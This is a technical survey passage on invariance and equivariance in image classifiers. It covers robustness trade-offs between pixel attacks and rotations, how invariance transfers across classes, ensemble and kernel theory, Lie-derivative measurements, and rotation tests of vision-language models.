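### A strong mark and a faint tint

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) used artificial data to prove that resistance to pixel changes can also conflict with invariance to rotations and shifts. In their data, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One pixel $x_0$ equals $y$ with probability $p_0$. The other $d$ pixels are independent and normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt d$ for some constant $\alpha$.

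The pixel $x_0$ carries a strong signal of the class, and each of the other pixels carries a weak one. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $\alpha = 2$, the weak signal averages only 0.036, which noise hides in any single pixel. But the sum of the other pixels has the correct sign 97.7% of the time. An attacker who may change every pixel by $2\eta$, or 0.072, can make the weak signals match the other class, but cannot reverse the sign of $x_0$. An attacker with an $\ell_1$ budget of 2 can reverse the sign of $x_0$, but hardly affects the sum.

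We need to consider only the signs of these two features. An image with a positive mark and a negative tint may be a positive image whose tint the pixel attacker reversed, or a negative image whose mark the $\ell_1$ attacker reversed. The two cases are equally likely and have opposite true labels, so any answer is wrong in one of them. The same holds for every other combination of signs. The classifier's error rates under the two attacks therefore sum to at least 100%, so its accuracy averaged over the two attacks is no better than guessing.

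Rotations and shifts can move the mark but cannot reverse it. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the pixels in a grid, give the mark some random variation, and let the attacker swap it with any of $N$ positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels each way give $N = 49$. After the swap, a classifier that uses the mark's usual position gets only tint there. A classifier that ignores all $N$ positions has to rely on the tint, which the pixel attacker controls. The average error rate is at least 50% minus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, so the two kinds of robustness are nearly mutually exclusive when $N$ is large.

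The proof works because every useful feature is vulnerable to at least one of the two attackers. If the data also had a third feature that was correct 99% of the time and that neither attacker could alter, a classifier using only that feature would be 99% accurate under both attacks. People recognize most photographs after either kind of change, so photographs presumably contain such features.

### Random rotations

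Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, proved a related result for random rotations instead of the worst one. In their data, the strong feature stays in place when the image turns, like a pixel at the centre, and is correct with probability $p$. The other pixels contain a faint pattern of positive and negative values that turns with the image. The pixel attacker can reverse this pattern. If a classifier's accuracy is $S$ on randomly rotated images and $P$ under the pixel attack, then

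$$P \le 1 - \frac{1-p}{p}\,S.$$

The proof again uses images whose two features disagree. Such an image may be unaltered but have a misleading strong feature, or an attacker may have reversed its pattern. A classifier that is right in the first case is wrong in the second.

The severity of the conflict depends on $p$. With $p = 0.6$, a classifier with 97% accuracy on rotated images can have at most 35% accuracy under the pixel attack. With $p = 0.9$, the limit is 89%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has accuracy $p$ on both tests, so the two goals conflict severely only if that feature, which survives both changes, is unreliable.

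The supplement to *Can we have it all?* also points out that, in this model, the pixel attacker can imitate a rotation by moving each pixel's average to the value it would have after the rotation. Accuracy under the pixel attack therefore cannot exceed accuracy on rotated images, so the model cannot explain networks that resist pixel changes but fail on rotated images, which adversarial training often produces.

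### Strengthening one kind of training

Kamath and colleagues trained networks on increasingly wide ranges of random rotations. The networks' predicted labels became more stable under rotation but less stable under pixel changes. On MNIST, as the range grew from 0 to ±180 degrees, an ordinary convolutional network's average distance to the decision boundary, measured with DeepFool, fell from about 5 to below 4. Its accuracy under pixel changes of up to 0.3 fell from about 65% to 20%. The 65% is suspiciously high, since Tramèr and Boneh's attacks reduced an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy to 0% at the same nominal limit. Kamath and colleagues may have used a weak attack or a different pixel scale.

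Networks with group convolutions showed the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so building in the symmetry did not prevent the loss of robustness to pixel changes. Their training data also included randomly rotated images, which the networks needed to handle angles between quarter turns.

Kamath and colleagues then increased the strength of adversarial training instead. As the networks became more resistant to pixel changes, fewer of their predicted labels stayed the same after a random rotation or shift. The trade-off looks smaller when measured by accuracy. The table shows results for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with random rotations over the full circle and pixel changes of up to 8 levels out of 255.

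| Training | Original images (%) | Rotated images (%) | Pixel attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 34.0 | 0.1 |
| Random rotations | 85.0 | 83.8 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 80.1 | 33.1 | 44.9 |
| Adversarial, then rotations | 85.5 | 84.0 | 0.0 |
| Rotations, then adversarial | 81.0 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Both at once | 54.6 | 53.7 | 32.8 |
| Both, with a curriculum | 65.0 | 61.4 | 36.0 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on rotated images by only about one point, although it lowered accuracy on the originals by 13. The conflict is clearer when a classifier is trained first for invariance and then for robustness to pixel changes, or the reverse, because the second stage erases the gains from the first. Training for both at once preserves some of each but greatly lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

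The curriculum reduces that trade-off by starting with easier examples. Each example has both a random rotation and an adversarial perturbation. Each time training lowers the learning rate (the size of the network's updates), it also widens the range of rotations, from 120 to 150 and then 180 degrees either way, and raises the limit on pixel changes, from 2 to 4 and then 8 levels. All three accuracies were higher than when the network trained on the hardest setting throughout. Most of the gain on original and rotated images came from raising the pixel limit gradually, since accuracy on them was still 62.2% and 61.1% when training used the full range of rotations from the start.

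Changing the network helped about as much. A ResNet-18 trained on both at once, without a curriculum, reached 65.3% accuracy on original images, 64.5% on rotated ones and 38.0% under the pixel attack. All three figures are higher than those of the VGG-16 trained with this curriculum, so the VGG-16's results are not a fixed limit.

### Training against several kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh tried to train a single network to resist the worst of several attacks. At each training step, their "max" method runs every attack on an image and trains on the most harmful result, while their "avg" method trains on all the results. Their geometric attack allowed the same range of rotations and shifts as Engstrom and colleagues' grid.

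On CIFAR-10, a network trained only against pixel changes of up to 4 levels classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack, but 8.7% when the attacker could choose either a pixel change or a rotation and shift. A network trained only on rotations and shifts scored 0% on the combined test. The "max" method reached 65.7%, 5.3 points below the best that the separate networks would allow. On MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.3, it reached 83.8%, 7.6 points below the corresponding limit of 91.4%. Both datasets therefore showed a trade-off, but a much weaker one than the artificial data, where robustness to one type of change almost ruled out robustness to the other.

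An attacker can also combine a weaker rotation with a weaker pixel change. Against this attack, the "max" networks' accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ perturbations had a smaller effect, lowering a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits a calculation for linear classifiers. If one full-strength perturbation reduces the correct class's lead by 3 and the other by 2, half of each reduces it by 2.5, less than the stronger one alone. Rotations don't scale this way, because rotating by half the allowed angle may already cause most of the reduction. Engstrom and colleagues also found that the accuracy losses from rotations and pixel changes roughly add up.

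Defending against three norms at once was less successful. On MNIST, a network trained against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and Euclidean perturbations seemed robust to gradient-based attacks, but attacks that use no gradients reduced its accuracy to about 50%. Its first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, so raising a black pixel slightly has no effect. The gradient there is zero and gives gradient-based attacks no direction to follow, but raising a few pixels by a large amount still changes the predicted label.

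The "max" and "avg" methods are also slow, because they run every attack on every image. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) proposes a stochastic method, based on the conjecture that training must cover every kind of perturbation, but not all at the same time. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) treats the difficulty as an optimization problem and weights the attacks by how smooth the loss is under each. Resistance to attacks in one norm still transfers poorly to attacks in another, as Scionis and colleagues' 2026 rankings showed.

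### Which limits apply to every classifier

The limit on the protected range applies to every classifier, however images are distributed, but it does not explain why protecting smaller ranges also does harm. Tramèr and colleagues found that MNIST networks trained against pixel changes of less than 0.1 already matched human labels less often than an undefended network did. This result concerns adversarial training, and a different method might avoid the harm.

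The theorems on rotations also cover every classifier, but only on their artificial data. They cannot hold for all data, because invariance does not in itself move the boundary closer. If a classifier's lead never changes by more than 10 per unit of distance, neither does its average over the four orientations, because quarter turns preserve distances. An image with a lead of 20 in every orientation is therefore at least 2 units from the boundary both before and after averaging. Averaging can reduce this minimum distance only for images whose lead is smaller in some other orientation.

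Some of the measured loss of accuracy under attack is avoidable. Tramèr and Boneh point out that rotated CIFAR-10 images have black corners, so a program could send those images to the network trained on rotations and all others to the network trained on pixel changes. If the attacker uses only one kind of change at a time, this combination would have an accuracy of about 77%, averaged over the two attacks. The single network trained with their "avg" method reached 73.0%, about four percentage points lower.

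## Invariance learned from data: evidence since 2020

Group convolutions cannot guarantee invariance when a solid object turns to show another side. Training images can include such turns, as well as any other change a camera can record. If data alone produced enough invariance, there would be little reason to build it into the network. This is largely the case for small shifts of photographs, which transformers tolerate about as well as convolutional networks of the same accuracy. But what a network learns about rotation from some classes hardly transfers to others.

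### Transfer between classes

A network that correctly labels rotated dogs and rotated cars may have learned that rotation never changes what an object is, or it may have learned separately what dogs and cars look like at each angle. Azulay and Weiss make a similar distinction for shifts, calling a system partially invariant if shifts leave its output unchanged only for patterns like those in its training set. To distinguish these cases, researchers transform images from only some classes during training, then test the same transformation on the other classes.

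In *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* (2020), Zaidi, Boix and colleagues ran this test on FaceScrub, a set of over 50,000 photographs of 388 people. During training, images of some people were transformed half of the time, while everyone else's appeared only in their original form. The network, a version of AlexNet, always had to choose among all 388 people. The twelve transformations included blur, noise, colour changes, rotations by 90 and 180 degrees, and "thinning", which squeezes the image to half its width.

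When only a few people had appeared transformed in training, the network recognized transformed images of them almost perfectly but failed on transformed images of everyone else. It had learned a shortcut, which was to classify any transformed face, such as an upside-down one, as one of those few people. The shortcut became less useful as more people appeared transformed, and accuracy on the others rose. The rise was large for blur and similar filters, smaller for thinning, and only a few percent for rotation, even with the largest number of rotated classes.

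Zaidi and colleagues also measured the invariance of individual units. If a unit's activity is $a$ on the original image and $b$ on the transformed one, its score is $1 - |a-b|/(a+b)$, averaged over the images that activate it. A unit that drops from 0.8 to 0.4 scores $1 - 0.4/1.2$, or 0.67. Networks with higher scores were more accurate on classes whose training images were never transformed. Networks could be accurate on the other classes without invariant units, so high accuracy on rotated test images is weak evidence of invariance if the same classes were rotated in training.

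The rotation result comes from one network design and one dataset. Faces may also be an unusually hard case, since people too have trouble recognizing them upside down. Zaidi and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet with a ResNet-18, but only for blur, filtering and noise, because ImageNet photographs already show objects at various angles. Transfer again improved with the number of transformed classes, though each added class helped less than the one before.

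### Rare classes

Real datasets often have thousands of images in some classes and only a handful in others. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, imitated this imbalance with Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. Each of their training sets had 7,864 images, with 4,828 in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. They made 30 such sets, ranking the classes by size in a different order each time so that no character was always rare. In one version they rotated every image once by a random angle. In a second they varied the brightness of the background, and in a third the thickness of the strokes.

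They measured invariance by how much the network's predicted probabilities changed when they transformed a test image. If the probabilities are $p_j$ before and $q_j$ after, the measure is the average of

$$\sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

which is 0 for an invariant network. A change from $(0.9, 0.1)$ to $(0.6, 0.4)$ gives 0.23.

For all three transformations, networks were less invariant on smaller classes. Showing the rare classes more often during training helped, but a large gap remained, because repeating the same five images adds no new transformations. The trend held even when every class had the same number of original characters and the larger classes just had more transformed copies. So the variety of transformations seen in a class mattered more than the number of different characters.

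As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues trained a second network, without class labels, to imitate the transformations found across the whole dataset, then used it to transform images from the rare classes. Combined with the best standard method for unequal class sizes, this raised average per-class accuracy on the stroke-thickness data from 50.4% to 56.8%. Applying the true transformation gave 60.4%. They did not test the remedy on rotation because they knew of no generator of this kind that had learned to rotate images. It brought no improvement on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species.

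### Why a complete class does not help an incomplete one

*On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) offers an explanation based on kernel regression, which predicts an image's label from its similarity to each training image. In theory, an infinitely wide network trained by gradient descent does the same, and its architecture determines the similarity measure.

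A small case shows what goes wrong. Take two pictures, A with target +1 and B with target −1, and give each an upright and an upside-down copy. Train on three of these images and leave out the upright A. Suppose the two copies of one picture have similarity 0.2, any copy of A has similarity 0.4 to any copy of B, and every image has similarity 1 to itself. Kernel regression finds weights for the three training images that reproduce their targets. These are 2.27 for the upside-down A and −1.59 for each copy of B. The prediction for the upright A is then

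$$0.2 \times 2.27 - 2 \times 0.4 \times 1.59 = -0.82,$$

so the method takes it for B.

Without the upside-down B in the training set, the prediction for A would have been −0.33, so including it made the prediction worse. The upside-down B only added another example labelled −1 that resembles the upright A more than the upside-down A does. The method did not learn from B that turning a picture upside down preserves its label.

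The prediction has the right sign if the classes differ more or if copies of the same picture are more alike. If the similarity between A and B is reduced from 0.4 to 0.1, the prediction is 0.05. If instead the similarity between copies is raised from 0.2 to 0.7, as for a picture that looks much the same upside down, the prediction is 0.46.

Perin and Deny's general formula covers two classes with $N$ poses each and one missing image. It arranges the images in a ring in which the classes alternate, and assumes that similarity depends only on how far apart two images are in the ring. The difference between the target and the prediction then has the size

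$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle \lambda^{-1} \rangle}.$$

The $\lambda$s are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, one for each wave pattern that fits round the ring. $\lambda_N$ is the eigenvalue of the fastest pattern, which alternates between +1 and −1 as the labels do. The denominator is the average of the inverses of all the eigenvalues. In the first example, the eigenvalues are 2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. Their inverses average 1.375, so $\varepsilon = 2.5/1.375 = 1.82$, and the prediction is $1 - 1.82 = -0.82$, as before. The predicted label is wrong whenever $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1.

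The error shrinks if the classes are far apart or the poses are so closely spaced that the missing one has near-identical neighbours of its own class. In both cases the method succeeds by filling a gap between similar images, without learning the symmetry. This may also be why blur transferred better than rotation in Zaidi and colleagues' experiments. Blurring a face leaves its light and dark areas in place, so the image stays similar to the sharp version, whereas turning the face by 90 degrees moves those areas and makes the image less similar.

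Experiments on MNIST agree with the theory. Perin and Deny made rotated copies of every digit at equally spaced angles and removed the upright copies of one class. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on the rest. With eight angles, all three did much worse on the missing pose than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but using more closely spaced angles did.

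The formula is a simplification because the theory keeps the measure of similarity fixed, while real networks change it as they train. The formula still predicted errors fairly well for pairs of digits, including the errors of a fully connected network of ordinary width, but not for a convolutional network that averages its last feature maps over all positions.

### When augmentation is enough

In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) studied networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data, fully augmented so that every class appears in every orientation. They proved that the average output of infinitely many such networks is exactly equivariant if the networks are infinitely wide.

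With both copies of A and B in the training set, the reason is easy to see. The two copies of a picture have the same label, so they also get the same weight, and the average prediction for any image $x$ is

$$\bar f(x) = w_A\,[k(x, A_1) + k(x, A_2)] + w_B\,[k(x, B_1) + k(x, B_2)],$$

where $k$ is the similarity. Turning $x$ upside down makes it as similar to $A_1$ as it was to $A_2$, and the reverse. The two terms in each bracket change places and their sum stays the same. The argument works at every stage of training and for any $x$, even one that looks nothing like A or B.

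*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends this result to networks of finite width, random augmentation and a wide range of architectures. The argument is simplest for a fully connected network, where any set of random starting weights is as likely as the same set with the first-layer weight patterns turned upside down. If the training data contain every image both ways up, the two networks in each such pair remain related in this way throughout training, so one responds to an image exactly as the other responds to its upside-down copy. The average over all the networks is therefore invariant, even though each network may be far from invariant.

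In practice, the average covers a limited number of networks. Gerken and Kessel's bound implies that halving the permitted deviation from the ideal average requires about four times as many networks. They trained convolutional networks on rotated pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits to see whether the invariance extended to unfamiliar images. The table shows how many orientations of a digit, on average, received the same label as the unrotated digit. All the methods used roughly the same number of parameters.

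| Method | Of 4 orientations | Of 8 | Of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, single network | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Augmentation, average of 100 networks | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
| Equivariant network | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |
| Rotation to a standard pose | 4.00 | 7.45 | 12.41 |

The ensemble matched the equivariant network except on quarter turns, the only rotations for which the network's design is exact on a pixel grid. The labels in this test were names of clothes, so the labels that stayed the same under rotation were still not correct. The theorem does not guarantee correct labels either, and it assumes that the programmer knows the transformation and applies it in full to every class. That is possible for rotations in the image plane, but much harder for changes of viewpoint when a sofa has been photographed only from the front.

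### The Lie derivative measure

To see how equivariant single networks become in practice, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, compared 410 image classifiers by their response to an infinitesimal transformation. Let $T_t$ rotate or shift an image by a small amount $t$. The Lie derivative of a network $f$ is

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0} T_t^{-1} f(T_t\,x).$$

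The derivative measures how fast the network's output changes as the image is transformed slightly and the transformation is then undone on the output. Class scores have no position or angle, so $T_t^{-1}$ leaves them unchanged. For a class score, the derivative is therefore the inner product of the score's gradient with the direction in which the image moves through pixel space.

For the two-pixel classifier with gradient $(3, 4)$, suppose a rotation moves the image by $(2, -1)$ per radian. The derivative is $6 - 4 = 2$, so a turn of 0.01 radians changes the score by about 0.02. If the rotation moves the image by $(4, -3)$ instead, the derivative is 0, although the image moves further. Gruver and colleagues square the length of the derivative, divide by the number of outputs, and average over images, so lower values mean greater equivariance.

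The measure also shows where in a network the error arises. If layer $h$ feeds into layer $f$, the chain rule gives

$$\mathcal{L}(f \circ h)(x) = (\mathcal{L}f)(h(x)) + df\,(\mathcal{L}h)(x),$$

so the total is the sum of each layer's own error, magnified or reduced by the layers after it through their derivative $df$. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from subsampling and from nonlinear functions such as ReLU. In transformers, the largest single source was the first step, which cuts the image into patches. The pattern in a ResNet-50 was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts, which points to aliasing as a common cause.

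Gruver and colleagues found that more accurate models had lower invariance errors for shifts, rotations and shears. At the same accuracy, convolutional networks and transformers showed no significant difference. Adding blurred pooling to a ResNet-50 reduced its error for shifts, but larger models, more data and better training methods reduced it more. One of these methods blends pairs of training images, which has no obvious connection with shifts.

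These results apply to small changes to familiar images. The models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and less still on medical images of tissue and retinas. Convolutional networks lost about as much equivariance as transformers. Schlesinger and colleagues found that the measure can favour networks with nearly constant output. Comparing trained models at equal accuracy reduces that problem. A small derivative at the original image is weak evidence of how a model behaves after the image is rotated by 30 degrees.

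### Which variations in the data produce invariance

Standard ImageNet training cuts a crop of random size and position from each photograph and enlarges it to fit the network. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) separated the effects of size and position by training a ResNet-18 on different kinds of crop.

| Training images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
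| Fixed crop from the centre | 63.5 |
| Random size, always centred | 67.8 |
| Fixed size, random position | 67.9 |
| Shifted by up to 30%, then fixed central crop | 69.1 |
| Shifted by up to 30%, then central crop of random size | 69.3 |
| Random size and position (standard) | 70.1 |

Random shifts alone produced most of the gain, although convolution should already handle shifts. Varying the crop size as well added almost nothing, but the distribution of sizes mattered. With the same range of sizes but mostly very small crops, accuracy fell to 63.7%, about the same as with no augmentation.

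Bouchacourt and colleagues then measured the invariance of the features just before the output. Their score was $(b-d)/b$, where $d$ is the distance between the features of an image and its transformed copy, and $b$ is the distance between those of two random images. It equals 1 when the transformation leaves the features unchanged. Training increased invariance to shifts and to changes in brightness and colour, but reduced invariance to rotation and shear. Average invariance to enlargement did not change. Most of the increase for shifts came from the photographs themselves, since training with random crops and mirror images raised it only slightly more. A vision transformer was a little more invariant to shifts than the ResNet-18, even before training.

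They also looked for the transformations that best turn one ImageNet photograph into another of the same class. Changes in appearance mattered most, and which ones mattered varied by class. Training increased invariance to changes common in the data and reduced invariance to others. This makes sense if the network learns whatever helps it classify. Most photographs are upright, so the direction of a line can be a clue to the class, and training only for accuracy does not discourage the network from using it.

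### Large pretrained encoders and small shifts

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of features for other programs to use, so a slight camera movement that changes the features may affect every one of those programs. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested two encoders trained on very large collections, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, along with several ordinary classifiers. They made the shifts realistic instead of circular by shrinking each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and moving a 224 by 224 crop within it.

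They used two tests, each with the worst shift within a given distance. The first checked whether the label stayed the same, and the second checked whether the encoder still picked the same picture as the most similar of 1,300 from the same class. The second test is very strict, because two pictures may be almost equally similar, and a tiny change in the features can then reverse their order.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Same label, 1 pixel (%) | Same label, 9 pixels (%) | Same nearest picture, 1 pixel (%) |
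|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, small | 78.3 | 89.8 | 75.2 | 59.2 |
| ConvNeXt, large | 83.5 | 94.4 | 85.7 | 65.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 | 85.4 | 65.3 | 57.0 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 93.5 | 84.2 | 62.4 |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 74.9 | 97.3 | 87.7 | 89.8 |

The figures come from 1,000 ImageNet images, and OpenCLIP's accuracy comes from a simpler classifier than the others'. A one-pixel shift could change DINOv2's label on about 7% of images and its nearest picture on 38%. Scale helped, since the large ConvNeXt was clearly more stable than the small one. The alias-free network was still the most stable in every column, even though its guarantee covers only circular shifts. Its advantage in label stability over the large models shrank to a few points at 9 pixels, and it was about 9 points less accurate than DINOv2 and the large ConvNeXt.

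### Rotation in vision-language models

Vision-language models combine an image encoder with a language model to answer questions about images. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, first tested four encoders, including DINOv2 and CLIP, on rotated letters and characters. They compared the features before and after rotation by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. The similarity stayed high up to about 30 degrees and then fell, most steeply for DINOv2. For characters from less familiar scripts, it did not always fall steadily.

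They then gave complete vision-language models two images and asked, "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?" The table shows how often the models correctly answered yes. The scripts column covers handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. They rotated letters and characters by 10 to 90 degrees, and photographs and sketches by 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

| Model | Printed letters (%) | 50 scripts (%) | Photographs (%) | Sketches (%) |
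|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 53.4 | 70.2 | 99.0 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6 | 55.1 | 85.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.3 | 13.6 | 55.3 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.6 | 13.5 | 29.2 | 5.7 |

When the second image was a rotated copy of something else, the models almost always correctly answered no, though GPT-5.2 did so for only 81% of the pairs from the 50 scripts. The smaller models answered no to nearly everything. GPT-5.2 did well on photographs, so these models do not miss rotations in every kind of image. Both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have since had successors.

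A classifier can keep the same label when an image is rotated without being able to recognize the rotation. If an encoder gives an image exactly the same features at every angle, a classifier that uses them will always give the image the same label, but no program that receives only those features can tell a rotated copy from an unrotated one. Comparing labels doesn't reveal a rotated copy either, because two different dogs get the same label, just as a dog and its rotated copy do. Recognizing the rotation requires equivariant features, which preserve both the object's details and its orientation.

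The low scores are therefore not evidence that the models mislabel rotated objects. When Qiu and colleagues asked the same models to name the object in these pairs from seven options, every model was right on all the photograph pairs and on at least 94% of the sketches. This does not prove invariance either, because each pair included the original image and a model could have named the object from that image alone.

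Some of the failures may also reflect a bias toward answering no. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.2 recognized 85% of rotated Malayalam characters, up from 34%, while its accuracy on pairs of different characters fell only from 94% to 91%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve. Most of the other models gave more correct yes answers with the examples, but also more incorrect ones.

A test that varied size came closer to measuring invariance. The models judged whether two images showed the same character, ignoring size. The second image was shrunk to between 10% and 90% of the original size. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The models were at least 95% accurate on English letters but only 74% to 83% accurate on the 50 scripts, so familiarity evidently matters for size as well as rotation.

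### Three-dimensional pose

All these tests rotate or resize a flat picture. When a chair tips over, parts that were hidden come into view, and the network has to recognize them. Perin and Deny cite several studies in which accuracy fell substantially for objects in unusual poses. They also cite a 2025 comparison by Ollikka and colleagues in which people outperformed the best image networks and most vision-language models. This implies that at least one vision-language model did at least as well as people.

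Perin and Deny point out that a child sees toys from every side but heavy furniture from only a few. Image collections have the same imbalance. If networks transferred invariance well between classes, training on images of toys from every side would help them recognize an overturned sofa. The experiments on faces, characters and digits suggest that such training would help little, though none of them used solid objects.

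### Design against scale

On ordinary photographs, Gruver and colleagues' comparison favours larger models and better training over designed equivariance. They also tested rotated MNIST, using a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of photographs and then trained further on the rotated digits. Its error was 1.14%, half that of Cohen and Welling's original group-convolution network (2.28%). The best equivariant network had an error of 0.68% without training on any photographs. Every digit class appeared at all angles in training, so this test does not measure transfer between classes.

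Building invariance into a network has a clearer advantage over learning it from data when examples are scarce, as with Ông and Bökman's aerial photographs or the rare classes of a large dataset. Built-in rotation invariance holds equally for a class with five pictures and one with five thousand.

Shifman and Weiss made large pretrained encoders more stable under shifts with a form of canonicalisation. Their method scores every possible crop of the image by a fixed rule and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the encoder. After a small shift, that crop is usually still in the image and still scores highest, so the encoder receives exactly the same pixels. The rule does not need to find the object, since even a score based on a random pattern of weights made the labels much more stable.

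A rule that favours prominent blobs made DINOv2 more stable without retraining the encoder. Under the worst one-pixel shift, the predicted label stayed the same for 98.8% of images, up from 93.5%, and the nearest image stayed the same for 95.1%, up from 62.4%. Both improved figures are higher than the alias-free network's. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.
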